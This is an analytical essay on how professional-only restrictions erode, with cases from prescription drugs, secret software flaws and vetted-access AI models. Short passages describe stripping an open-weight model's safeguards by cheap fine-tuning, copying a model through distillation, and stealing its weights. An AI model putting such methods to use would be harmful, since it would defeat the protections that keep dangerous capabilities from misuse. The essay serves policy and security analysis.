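# How Restrictions to Professional-Only Access Erode Over Time

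## What professional-only access is and how it ends

A professional-only restriction lets only vetted specialists or organisations obtain or use a capability. Prescription medicines are the familiar example. Journals sometimes withhold part of a finding from general readers, makers of software for breaking into computers sell it to security professionals, and AI companies reserve some models for customers they have checked. The reasoning is much the same in each case, that the capability is useful to trained people but could do serious harm in other hands. How long a restriction lasts depends a good deal on the kind of capability it covers.

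Every professional-only access rule has a gatekeeper, such as a prescriber, regulator, journal, software vendor or AI company, that decides whom to admit. An authorised holder is a person or organisation the gatekeeper has admitted, and the excluded group is the people the rule exists to keep out.

In the United Kingdom, a patient needs a health professional's prescription to get an antibiotic, and a pharmacist supervises its preparation. The gatekeepers are the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which sorts medicines into classes, and the prescriber, who decides patient by patient. The pharmacy and the patient are both authorised holders, though the patient's authority extends only to treating the illness in question. The excluded group is everyone who would take the drug without a clinician's judgement. According to MHRA's *Medicines* guidance, a medicine stays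 on prescription if it could endanger health without medical supervision even when used correctly, if people often use it incorrectly and dangerously, if its effects need more study, or if clinicians normally inject it. US law, as published by GovInfo, applies a similar test, requiring a prescription when a drug's toxicity or the way people take it makes it unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision.

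The MHRA acknowledges that people get quicker relief and more say over their own treatment when they can buy a medicine directly, and that requiring a prescription takes some of that away.

A restriction can work against some people and fail against others, so anyone judging it has to name the group it excludes. An identity check on customers that stops a bored teenager may barely slow a criminal organisation. It also helps to separate access from capability. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) criticise debate about AI for merging two decisions, how capable a system may become and who may have a given capability. A professional-only restriction settles only the second.

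### Four kinds of restricted thing

When a restricted physical substance leaks, only a limited amount gets out. Someone who gets hold of a box of tablets has only that box, so a continuing habit or business needs a continuing source. A gatekeeper who shuts off that source can stop the supply, at least until another opens. Physical stock can also be counted. The US Drug Enforcement Administration oversees what it calls a closed system of distribution for controlled medicines, in which manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals and prescribers register and keep records. Those who hold stock must take a physical inventory at least every two years and report a theft or significant loss within one business day. The system had 2,226,378 registrants in 2025, which is a lot to monitor, but a missing bottle at least creates a mismatch between the stock and the records.

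Knowledge needs to escape only once, because anyone who passes on a recipe or a laboratory method still has it afterwards. In *Structured Access*, a chapter on how developers should release AI, Shevlane (2022) points out that people who share information cannot take it back if it later turns out to be harmful, and cannot stop the recipients from sharing it further. Partial disclosure does little to help, because instructions with too little detail are useless, and those with enough detail for good uses can also be used for harm. Shevlane's argument fits software best, since a laboratory method also requires equipment, materials and practice, and its text may escape well before anyone outside can do the work.

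A copyable tool is a file that does the job itself, such as a program that breaks into a certain make of phone, or the file that contains a trained AI model. It leaks as easily as knowledge does and is easier to use, because the recipient only has to run it. But it can become less useful over time. For example, a break-in program that exploits one flaw fails on every device whose owner has installed the fix.

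The provider of a hosted service keeps the technology on its own premises or computers, takes requests and sends back results, so the user never receives the technology itself. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The arrangement predates AI and is used in other fields. For example, some laboratories make DNA to order and can screen each order before filling it. Toh and Jain list what a provider of a hosted AI system can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the protections, or shut the system down. The provider loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

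So an intruder who gets into a hosted service is more like someone who has stolen a box of tablets than someone who has stolen the recipe, because the provider can cut off the supply. But the provider cannot recall what the service has already delivered, such as computer code or DNA.

Many restricted things belong to more than one kind. A medicine is a substance, while the method for making it is knowledge. An AI model is a hosted service, but it becomes a copyable tool if someone steals the file. An estimate that treats the model only as a service will miss the theft, which is the event that matters most.

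### The AI terms

The AI models discussed here are computer programs that learn from data. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns, which largely determine what it produces. Someone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without its developer. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet, through a website or an interface that lets other software send it requests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download.

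The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of co-authors, describes *fine-tuning* as further training that adapts a finished model to a task or makes it more useful in general. Fine-tuning can also give a model skills its developer left out, or change what it refuses to do. In *distillation*, another form of training, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, which any customer of a hosted model receives, so some of the model's ability can be copied even if its weights stay secure.

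*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, including input and output filters, monitoring, and account bans. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the surrounding safeguards and fine-tune away the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Toh and Jain, reviewing earlier experiments, estimate that this takes a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. They also conclude that the safety of the model a developer tests before release is poor evidence about the safety of the altered versions other people make from it.

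This is why a vetted access programme, in which an AI company gives checked users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets, normally relies on the company hosting the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders of computer systems better AI than their attackers have, grades access by how dangerous the capability is. Developers would promote access to the least dangerous capabilities, manage access to those in the middle, and deny access to the most dangerous by default.

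### Six ways a restriction ends

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release policies, lists the routes by which a determined adversary might get around the withholding of an AI model: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign companies. When the list is extended to cover medicines, research findings and the gatekeeper's own decisions, the routes fall into six groups.

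Diversion and resale occur when someone the gatekeeper has approved, rightly or wrongly, passes a restricted product or service to someone who is not authorised. For example, a patient may sell tablets, or a customer may resell use of a hosted model. Better security against break-ins does not help, because the holder already has access. The amount of diversion depends on how many holders there are and what they stand to gain.

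Outsiders can use shared or stolen credentials to pose as authorised holders. The DEA treats practitioners sharing their login credentials as a warning sign of diversion. It also observed a rise in fraudulent electronic prescriptions between 2021 and 2023, partly because of identity theft. In these cases the gatekeeper still supplies the goods itself, so it can stop as soon as it notices they are going to the wrong person.

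Someone who steals or copies a restricted item no longer has to go through the gatekeeper. A stolen substance eventually runs out, whereas a stolen file may be copied again and again. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists protection of a model's weights separately from protection of the insights behind its training. The distinction helps in estimating how soon a restricted model could escape control, because a thief with the weights has the model immediately, while a rival who has learned the methods must still find the computers and train one.

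Independent replication requires no leak. Another laboratory makes the same discovery, or another company builds an adequate substitute, meaning a different product that does the restricted job well enough for the excluded group's purpose. Falling costs strongly favor this route in AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. By her rule of thumb, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Distillation falls between copying and replication, since the builder makes a new model but learns from the restricted one. In practice, it makes a substitute available sooner.

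Someone can also modify something already public until it does the same job as the restricted product, even if that product stays restricted. In AI, the main example is fine-tuning an open-weight model. Toner worries about a related possibility, that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would end a restriction with very little warning, because the people who benefit already have the model.

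Finally, the body that restricts access may decide to lift the restriction. The MHRA moves medicines from prescription-only to pharmacy sale, and from there to ordinary shops, after weighing clinical studies, experience of use and expert advice. Its list of such changes runs from 1991 to September 2026. Often the change covers only a smaller pack or a narrower range of uses, and the MHRA rarely puts a medicine back on prescription. An AI company can also restrict a model again after opening it to the public if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights.

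These routes run at the same time, and the restriction lasts until the first one succeeds. They serve different people, though, because training a rival model takes money and expertise that someone buying a stolen login does not need.

### Keeping people out, or buying time

Some restrictions, such as the prescription rule for antibiotics, are meant to keep a group out permanently. The antibiotic rule still works if a few packets are diverted. A gatekeeper with this aim wants to know how much gets through each year and whether the amount is growing.

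Other restrictions are meant to buy time. The gatekeeper expects the capability to spread and wants software repaired, vaccines developed, or hospitals prepared before it does. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that AI policy should plan around it, because trying to stop a fixed capability from ever spreading would be both intrusive and ineffective. She compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons. States can police uranium because a bomb takes a lot of it. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

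The argument depends on the cost of replication. It is persuasive for abilities that cheaper computing and better methods bring within general reach, and much weaker for a substance that remains hard to make and that users consume. Toner does not promise that the extra time will be enough, since the buffer may be too short or the repairs too difficult. She thinks the buffer could be lengthened by delaying the spread of dangerous abilities or by forecasting them earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

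When a restriction is meant to buy time, its duration is the main question, because its value depends on what people complete before it ends. Nine months is enough if hospitals can repair their systems in six, but too short if most need two years. Commey formalizes this condition for a scheme that gives selected defenders a model before its public release. Let $T_P$ be the time at which they finish deploying their protection, $T_S$ the time at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and $\tau$ the scheduled date of public release. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if $T_P < \min(T_S, \tau)$. A later release date therefore doesn't help if adversaries obtain a substitute before the defenders finish deploying.

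Restriction also delays the defenders whom the gatekeeper leaves out. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years. These values are assumptions chosen to explore the model. Under them, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and defenders have a 50% chance, so the restriction leaves the adversaries ahead. Casual attackers, however, have few other routes to the capability, and public release would give them nearly all of it at once. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better, and each of the four release policies in the model comes out best under some assumptions.

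There is also disagreement about what restrictions delay. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a critique of limits on AI for hacking, accepts that they cause a delay, but mainly to particular attacks on particular products. It argues that the general class of ability has already spread. It also rejects the argument that outsiders lack the expertise to build the supporting software that makes weaker models effective, because state-aligned groups and organised criminals have that expertise, and anyone can use the software once somebody publishes it. This point is stronger when a restriction is meant to exclude those groups than when it is meant to stop unskilled attackers before the software is published. Either way, a named model may stay restricted long after attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, so defenders preparing for attacks need to estimate when the ability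 will spread.

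## Choosing what counts as the end, and measuring the time to it

One person may estimate that a restriction will last three months and another ten years, and both can be right if they are dating different events. An estimate therefore needs to name the capability, the excluded group and the dated event that counts as the end. The forecast "this model will leak within a year" specifies none of these. A better forecast estimates how many months will pass between the opening of a vetted access programme and the day criminals without their own researchers can download a model that finds software flaws as well as the restricted one. Someone can check that forecast later, for example by noting when an open-weight model first matches the restricted model's score on a named test. The estimate also needs a start date, which is not always the day a gatekeeper announces the rule.

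### Four end points

First unauthorised use happens when one member of the excluded group gets the capability. It often comes early, because one careless or dishonest authorised holder is enough, and it is hard to date, because the person has good reason to hide it. This end point matters most when a single use could be disastrous, and very little for something like an antibiotic.

Steady supply begins when anyone in the excluded group who looks for the capability can get it repeatedly, at a price they will pay. If the capability is a file, steady supply can begin the day someone first posts it publicly.

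A restriction ends in practice when an adequate substitute becomes public, but only for the groups whose purposes the substitute serves. For example, a mediocre hacking model may be enough for a fraudster but of no interest to a foreign intelligence service.

Formal opening is the day the gatekeeper lifts the rule. It is the easiest of the four endpoints to date because the gatekeeper normally publishes the decision. But measuring to formal opening tends to overstate how long a restriction kept people out, because a gatekeeper may lift a rule years after the excluded group has found a way around it, or never lift it.

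When a restriction is meant to give defenders time, the end point to forecast is usually when people outside the profession have a steady supply of the restricted item or an adequate substitute, whichever comes first.

### Hazard, half-life and cases that have not ended

The hazard rate, written $\lambda$, is the chance per unit of time that the end point occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The survival curve $S(t)$ gives the share of restrictions still holding at time $t$. If the hazard never changes, the two are related by

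$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The half-life is the time at which $S(t)$ reaches one half. Solving $e^{-\lambda t} = 1/2$ gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.693}{\lambda}$$

Under a constant hazard, the mean duration is $1/\lambda$ and the half-life is about 69% of that, because a few very long-lived restrictions pull the mean up. Using the mean as the typical duration overstates the half-life by about 44%.

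Most collections of cases include restrictions that are still in force. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the observer knows only that they have lasted at least this long. Leaving them out makes restrictions look shorter-lived than they are, since the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to still be in force.

Suppose two of five restrictions ended, after one and three years, and the other three still hold after two, four and six years. Averaging only the two that ended gives two years, which is far too low. The Kaplan–Meier method uses all five. Each time a restriction ends, the method multiplies the running survival figure by the share of cases then under observation that lasted past that point. At one year, four of five survive, giving 0.80. At three years, only three cases are still under observation and two of them survive, giving $0.80 \times 2/3 = 0.53$. The curve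 has not reached one half, so the half-life appears to lie beyond the six years of data. Assuming a constant hazard instead, the rate is the number of endings divided by the total years observed, $2/16 = 0.125$ a year, which gives a half-life of 5.5 years. Five cases are too few to choose between these answers, but both are well above two years.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored cases would have gone on to behave like the rest. This assumption is wrong if cases can no longer be followed for a reason connected with failure, for example when a company stops publishing figures on a programme that is going badly.

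A constant hazard also implies that age makes no difference, so that a restriction ten years old is as likely to end next year as a new one. This is often wrong. The hazard falls over time in a collection that mixes fragile restrictions with sturdy ones, because the fragile ones go first. It rises when outsiders are getting better at the restricted task, as they do when computing gets cheaper. And it can jump in a day after a theft or a published hint. The remedy is to add up the hazard period by period:

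$$S = e^{-(\lambda_1 t_1 + \lambda_2 t_2 + \dots)}$$

If the hazard is 0.1 a year for three years and 0.6 in the fourth, 41% of restrictions are still in place after four years, compared with 67% if the hazard had stayed at 0.1.

### Secret software flaws

Secret software flaws are the best-measured case. A government agency or company that finds a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no publicly released fix, may keep it secret so that only its own specialists can use it. The restriction ends when an outsider finds the flaw too.

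Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 exploits covering 2002 to 2016 in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The exploits came from a private research group they called BUSBY. For the survival analysis they kept 127 that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or public because of someone outside the group. They measured the time from when the group found a flaw to when an outsider disclosed it. Of the four end points, this is the closest to steady supply, since anyone can then read about the flaw, although disclosure often brings a fix.

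The exploits had an estimated mean life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.39 to 8.84). A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted longer than 9.53 years.

The mean can be reproduced from their year-by-year table. Outsiders had made 63 of the 127 public, and 64 were still secret. If each event fell in the middle of its year, the 63 stayed secret for about 148 years in total, and the 64 had been secret for about 286 so far. Dividing 63 endings by 434 years gives a hazard of 0.145 a year, and so a mean of $1/0.145$, or 6.9 years. The 63 alone averaged 2.3 years, so leaving out the 64 censored cases would have cut the estimate by two-thirds.

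With that hazard, the half-life should be $0.693 \times 6.9$, or about 4.8 years. Ablon and Bogart's own median, from a Kaplan–Meier curve that does not assume a constant hazard, is 5.07 years, with an interval of 3.71 to 7.55. The two agree well in the middle of the curve but not at its start:

| Time since discovery | Still secret, from the data | Still secret, constant hazard of 0.145 |
|---|---|---|
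| 1 year | 79% | 87% |
| 2 years | 71% | 75% |
| 3 years | 63% | 65% |
| 5 years | 50% | 48% |
| 8 years | 33% | 31% |

In the first year, 21% became public, while a constant hazard predicts about 13%. Ablon and Bogart still judged the hazard to be roughly constant because the yearly figures are so uncertain. For a planned restriction of a year or less, though, the constant-hazard formula is too optimistic.

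The report's other well-known figure, that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, is a median share of the stock, not a hazard. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into 365-day windows, calculated the share of the group's stock that had died in each, and took the median, 5.76%. With 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, and with a single 14-year window the share was about 40%. The stock in each window included old exploits that had already survived the risky early period, some whose status was uncertain, and some in abandoned products that their makers will never fix. Treating 5.76% as a yearly chance of ending would give a half-life of almost 12 years, more than double the measured one.

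The 6.9-year figure also does not measure how long an exploit stays useful. Researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stop working because programmers rewrite the surrounding code, and that rediscovery by someone else is less common. The report counts 21 exploits lost to rewriting separately from the 127. To estimate how long a tool will keep working, a holder has to count rewriting as a competing risk, meaning another way for the same restriction to end.

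### Why another study found more rediscovery

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from the records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library with 57 records. Herr and colleagues compared the 10.8% to 21.9% range for the other three projects with RAND's 5.8% and disputed that the true rate could be so low.

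Part of that gap comes from comparing different quantities. *Taking Stock* estimates how often someone else finds a newly discovered flaw within a year. The RAND figure that best matches this is the 21% from the survival table, which falls inside the range Herr and colleagues report. The 21% would be somewhat lower if the table included the exploits that Ablon and Bogart set aside.

The rest of the difference is real. BUSBY's researchers were building exploits that customers could use, while many of the people in the other dataset were searching the same few popular programs, and the major vendors paid rewards for reports. More people searching the same code means more duplicates. The clocks also differ. Herr and colleagues' clock starts with the first report to the vendor and effectively stops when the vendor publishes a fix, since few people bother to report a flaw that is already fixed.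 For some open-source projects, that window may be as short as seven days. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but the project's page credits only one. So 12.7% probably understates how often two parties find the same flaw.

Rediscovery in that dataset was also fast at first and then slowed. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had been rediscovered after one month and 20.2% after three. If the first month's hazard had continued, the three-month figure would have been about 36%. Some of the slowdown occurred because flaws were fixed and people stopped reporting them, but some probably occurred because the easy flaws were rediscovered first.

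For forecasting, *Taking Stock* is the better guide when many people are already looking for a secret, and the RAND curve is better when few are.

### Whether AI has shortened these lives

Both studies predate AI tools that search code for flaws. The clearest sign of change comes from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by the start of 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. Tarreau added that two people finding the same bug had never happened before and now happened daily. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, later complained of "enormous duplication" from people running the same tools. According to the Slashdot item *Linus Torvalds*, new kernel documentation warned that several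 researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day.

Flaws that common tools can find may now stay secret for only days, but other evidence suggests that this isn't true of every flaw. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo ran three AI models on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and errors, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one model each.

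With only three searchers in one experiment, Echo found that 21 of 121 issues (17%) had more than one finder, compared with 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. All three models used the same search method, which probably raised the overlap, but the result is still compatible with a higher rediscovery hazard than in 2017. It is therefore weaker evidence against rediscovery than the headline suggests. It mainly shows that one more search by one more model will miss most of what another model found.

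Two experiments directly tested whether other models can find flaws that AI has already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws connected with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose preview version prompted much of this year's bug-hunting. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models below the frontier on flaws that an AI analyser from the company AISLE had found. Across all runs, the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeated scans helped, and spreading the same number of scans across different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws.

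The results are consistent with each other if outsiders' success depends on how many attempts they make as well as how good their models are. If one scan misses a flaw, there is a fair chance that it will be found by the twentieth. But both experiments gave the models the file containing the flaw, and an outsider searching a large program would not know where to look.

A hint can supply that information. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who used AI agents to find a flaw before a public fix existed, knowing only roughly what it concerned. Experienced exploit developers had already told Ablon and Bogart (2017) that they could find a bug from a remark about which piece of code contained it. AI agents make that possible for many more people. The hazard for a secret flaw may therefore stay low for years and then jump when a rumour spreads, which a constant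 rate cannot describe.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. If the number of undiscovered flaws had stayed the same, doubling the disclosures would double the hazard and cut RAND's half-life from 4.8 years to 2.4. That assumption is shaky, because people write new code all the time and nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws exist.

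None of this evidence comes from tracking a set of secret flaws from discovery to disclosure, as Ablon and Bogart did, so it can't provide a new half-life to replace theirs. But it does suggest that 6.9 years is too long for a flaw found today in popular open-source code. A sensible forecast would assign a life of days or weeks to flaws that public tools already report, and a much longer one, perhaps still several years, to flaws that only the best models or specialists can find. As public tools improve, they can begin to report a flaw from the second group while its holder is still relying on it.

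### The cases nobody counts

Restrictions make news only when they fail, so a list of memorable examples will be a list of failures. Such a list, which might start with the leak of EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, can show how restrictions fail, but not how often or how soon. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in that leak, which would make the rediscovery rate 20%. They advised treating this figure with scepticism because outsiders do not know what share of the agency's stock of flaws had leaked.

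Research on flaws had the same weakness for years. In Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*, Ablon described the RAND study as the first that did not depend on manufactured data or on already discovered flaws. Another RAND study, which used public records of flaws, found much shorter average life spans, with 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years, for its two longest-lived categories of software. Public records contain only disclosed flaws, so flaws still kept secret cannot lengthen the average.

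Hidden failures create the opposite error. Ablon and Bogart acknowledged that some exploits they counted as secret may not have been. A vendor may fix a flaw without saying so, and a researcher who finds one may keep it for a hacking contest or an employer. The RAND estimate therefore measures the time to disclosure. Outsiders first found the flaws some unknown time earlier, so the estimate is an upper limit on the time to first unauthorised use.

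The best protection against selection bias is to list every restriction of a given type that began in a chosen period, find out what happened to each, and treat those still in force as censored. Ablon and Bogart could come close to this because they had the holder's own inventory, although it left out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits connected with current operations. Few gatekeepers publish such an inventory. Without one, a half-life estimated from well-known cases is probably too short for the population as a whole, and researchers should say how they found their cases.

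## Comparison cases: medicines that authorised holders pass on

Medicines usually leak through people who are allowed to have them. Because LSD, MDMA, OxyContin and retatrutide are all well-known failures, they can show when a leak starts, who starts it and how much gets through, but not how often leaks happen.

### LSD: eight years to the first outsiders

Albert Hofmann, a chemist at the Swiss company Sandoz, first made LSD in 1938 and discovered its effects by taking it himself in 1943. In 1947 Sandoz began supplying it to psychiatrists and researchers as Delysid, usually free of charge. The company suggested that doctors give it to patients to bring out repressed memories in psychotherapy, or take it themselves to get some idea of what a psychotic patient goes through. The suggestion that doctors take it themselves had already made the distinction between doctor and subject less clear.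 Sandoz decided whose requests to fill but had little control over what the recipients did with the drug.

By the mid-1950s LSD had reached people who were neither patients nor researchers. Al Hubbard, an American businessman without medical training, took it early in the decade and gave it to a wide range of acquaintances. One was the novelist Aldous Huxley, who first took LSD in December 1955, about eight years after Delysid's launch. In Los Angeles, some psychiatrists gave it to artists, writers and actors in sessions that were hard to tell from social occasions.

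The LSD in these circles still came from Sandoz, through people the company had approved. In 1961 Michael Hollingshead, an Englishman living in New York, introduced the Harvard psychologist Timothy Leary to LSD, using a supply that came from a gram a doctor had ordered from Sandoz. A gram is several thousand doses, so one approved order could supply a large group of outsiders. With most medicines, a holder would have to divert a much larger quantity to supply as many people.

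Illicit manufacture came later. In 1963, about 16 years after the launch, US agents arrested two men in California for selling LSD that Sandoz had not supplied. In 1965 Owsley Stanley, a self-taught chemist in the same state, began making LSD in bulk. Sandoz stopped supplying the drug that August, 18 years after it began, and ended its sponsorship of American research the following spring.

By then the illegal market no longer depended on Sandoz. The withdrawal mainly affected the authorised holders, who lost their source while street supply was growing. For a forecaster, the withdrawal date of 1965 is the easiest to find but the least informative, because Sandoz was reacting to a restriction that had already failed. The more useful dates are about 1955, when unauthorised use began, and 1963 to 1965, when supply became steady.

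MDMA, later sold as ecstasy, was not legally restricted when American therapists took it up in the late 1970s. Leo Zeff, a Californian psychologist, began introducing it to colleagues in 1977. They kept it out of the press and largely out of the journals because they expected publicity to bring a ban. This relied on the discretion of everyone who knew about the drug, including the people who made it. It never covered everybody, since chemists had already found MDMA in street tablets in Chicago in the early 1970s. Around 1983 a distributor who knew of the drug through the same network began selling it openly in Texas. The DEA proposed a ban in 1984 and imposed one in July 1985. The therapists' silence had therefore delayed open sale by about six years at most, and the distributor faced no penalty for breaking it.

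### OxyContin: four years to the first reports

OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1995, and Purdue Pharma launched it in 1996. Reports of abuse and diversion began to surface in early 2000, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress. That was about four years after the launch, roughly half the time LSD took to spread beyond medicine.

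The four years are an upper limit on the time to first diversion. Someone has to misuse a drug before a doctor, police officer or journalist can notice, and a few scattered cases would not have looked like a pattern.

The legal rule did not change during those years, but more people came to hold the drug legally. Purdue expanded its sales force and, as the GAO described, encouraged primary care doctors as well as specialists to prescribe OxyContin as a first opioid for moderate to severe non-cancer pain. By 2001 it was the most prescribed brand-name narcotic for moderate to severe pain in the US. When only cancer specialists prescribe a painkiller, relatively few people hold it and most of them need every tablet. Prescribing it for ordinary pain puts it in many more homes, often with tablets left over.

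Thieves can take those tablets from a warehouse, a pharmacy or a bathroom cabinet. A prescriber can supply more than a patient needs, out of carelessness, because the patient lied, or for money. Patients can then share or sell what they do not use. Over-prescribing makes sharing more likely, since a patient who needs ten tablets and receives thirty has twenty left over.

Enforcement figures are a poor guide to when OxyContin diversion increased. Drug Policy Facts' *OxyContin Investigations, Arrests, and Seizures, 1996-2002* reproduces the GAO's count of 313 DEA investigations and 401 arrests between fiscal years 1996 and 2002. Of these, 257 investigations and 302 arrests came in the last two years, after the DEA adopted an action plan for the drug. Diversion probably did increase, but the DEA was also looking much harder for it. Several physicians and pharmacists were among those arrested,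 and 15 health professionals gave up or lost their registration to handle controlled drugs.

In a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, the GAO said that fast-growing sales may have created more opportunities to get the drug illicitly, and that a history of prescription drug abuse in areas such as Appalachia may have made some states more vulnerable. It could not test either idea because the data on abuse and diversion were unreliable, incomplete and late. The four-year figure is therefore better evidence of when people noticed the diversion than of how much there was.

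### Where people get the pills now

Better data now come from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency, runs every year. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) estimates that 6.9 million people aged 12 or older misused prescription opioids in 2025 and 3.9 million misused prescription stimulants, such as Adderall.

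The agency's detailed tables for the 2024 survey show where people who had misused a drug in the past year most recently got it. Respondents could choose only one source.

| Source of the drug, 2024 | Pain relievers | Stimulants |
|---|---|---|
| Own prescription, from one or more doctors | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Friend or relative, free | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| Friend or relative, bought | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Friend or relative, taken without asking | 4.0% | 3.3% |
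| Dealer or other stranger | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Stolen from a clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Some other way | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Friends and relatives together supplied 42.3% of those who misused pain relievers and 69.1% of those who misused stimulants. Dealers and strangers supplied far fewer, and direct theft from health providers was rare. But some thefts are probably counted under dealers, because buyers seldom know where a dealer's stock came from.

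When a friend or relative had given the drug for free, SAMHSA also asked where that person had got it. The giver had their own prescription in 87.5% of cases for pain relievers and 89.5% for stimulants. Combining the two tables gives a rough estimate of how much misuse involves drugs from the user's own prescription or a gift from someone who had one. The estimate is about 70% for both pain relievers (42.5% plus 87.5% of 31.3%) and stimulants (23.2% plus 89.5% of 52.6%). The true figures are probably higher, because many of the pills that people bought or took from relatives must also have begun as prescriptions.

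The first row of the table needs care because SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) defines misuse as any use a doctor did not direct, including taking a medicine in larger amounts, more often or for longer than prescribed. Someone who takes four of their own tablets instead of two has misused a medicine, but nobody without a prescription has obtained it. Leaving out everyone who used their own prescription gives a better estimate of diversion. Among the rest, friends and relatives supplied about 74% of those who misused pain relievers and 90% of those who misused stimulants.

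By the same adjustment, about 4.3 million people, or 1.5% of the population aged 12 or older, most recently misused a pain reliever that a doctor had not prescribed for them. For stimulants, it was about 2.9 million, or 1.0%. These counts leave out respondents who did not name a source.

They also leave out some of the people most likely to buy from dealers. The survey covers households, shelters, college dormitories and similar places, but not prisons, long-term hospitals or homeless people outside shelters. Its misuse figures also exclude illegally made fentanyl, although a pill bought from a stranger may well contain it. The finding that most diverted pills pass between people who know each other is well supported for the general population, but much less certain for people with severe addictions.

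Leaks through sharing are harder to shorten or slow than leaks through theft. A student who gives a friend two tablets before an exam leaves no gap in any pharmacy's records, and neither of them is likely to think of it as trafficking.

### Done Global: a gatekeeper selling admission

Done Global, a Californian company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) over the internet, sold the prescribing decision itself, whereas in the earlier cases a doctor made a real decision and the medicine was diverted afterwards. Emergency rules introduced in March 2020 had allowed US clinicians to prescribe controlled drugs without first seeing the patient in person. Done charged a monthly fee and specialised in stimulants.

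The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of the scheme at Done, the digital health company. Done spent over $40 million on social media advertising. It capped first appointments at half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to patients they did not believe had ADHD. Software then generated refill requests for clinicians to sign, and the company paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued for patients held involuntarily in psychiatric care and for some who had died. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients, about 60 each, without examining any of them or reading their records.

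Prosecutors said Done unlawfully distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills. Pharmacies dispensed them on prescriptions signed by licensed clinicians, so a stock count would not have found any missing. The DEA's system of registration and inventory was almost useless here because the paperwork was in order.

Pharmacies acted well before the courts did. In 2022 national chains began blocking Done's prescriptions over safety concerns, and the founder, Ruthia He, set up a second company to keep the supply going. According to the DEA (2025), a jury convicted Ruthia He and Brody on 18 November 2025 of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. Ruthia He was also convicted of conspiring to obstruct justice. On 7 July 2026, four years after the pharmacies' first refusals, a court sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them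 $1 million. A second gatekeeper who can refuse a prescription is a much faster control than a prosecution, though the effect of a shutdown also depends on how quickly other suppliers fill the gap.

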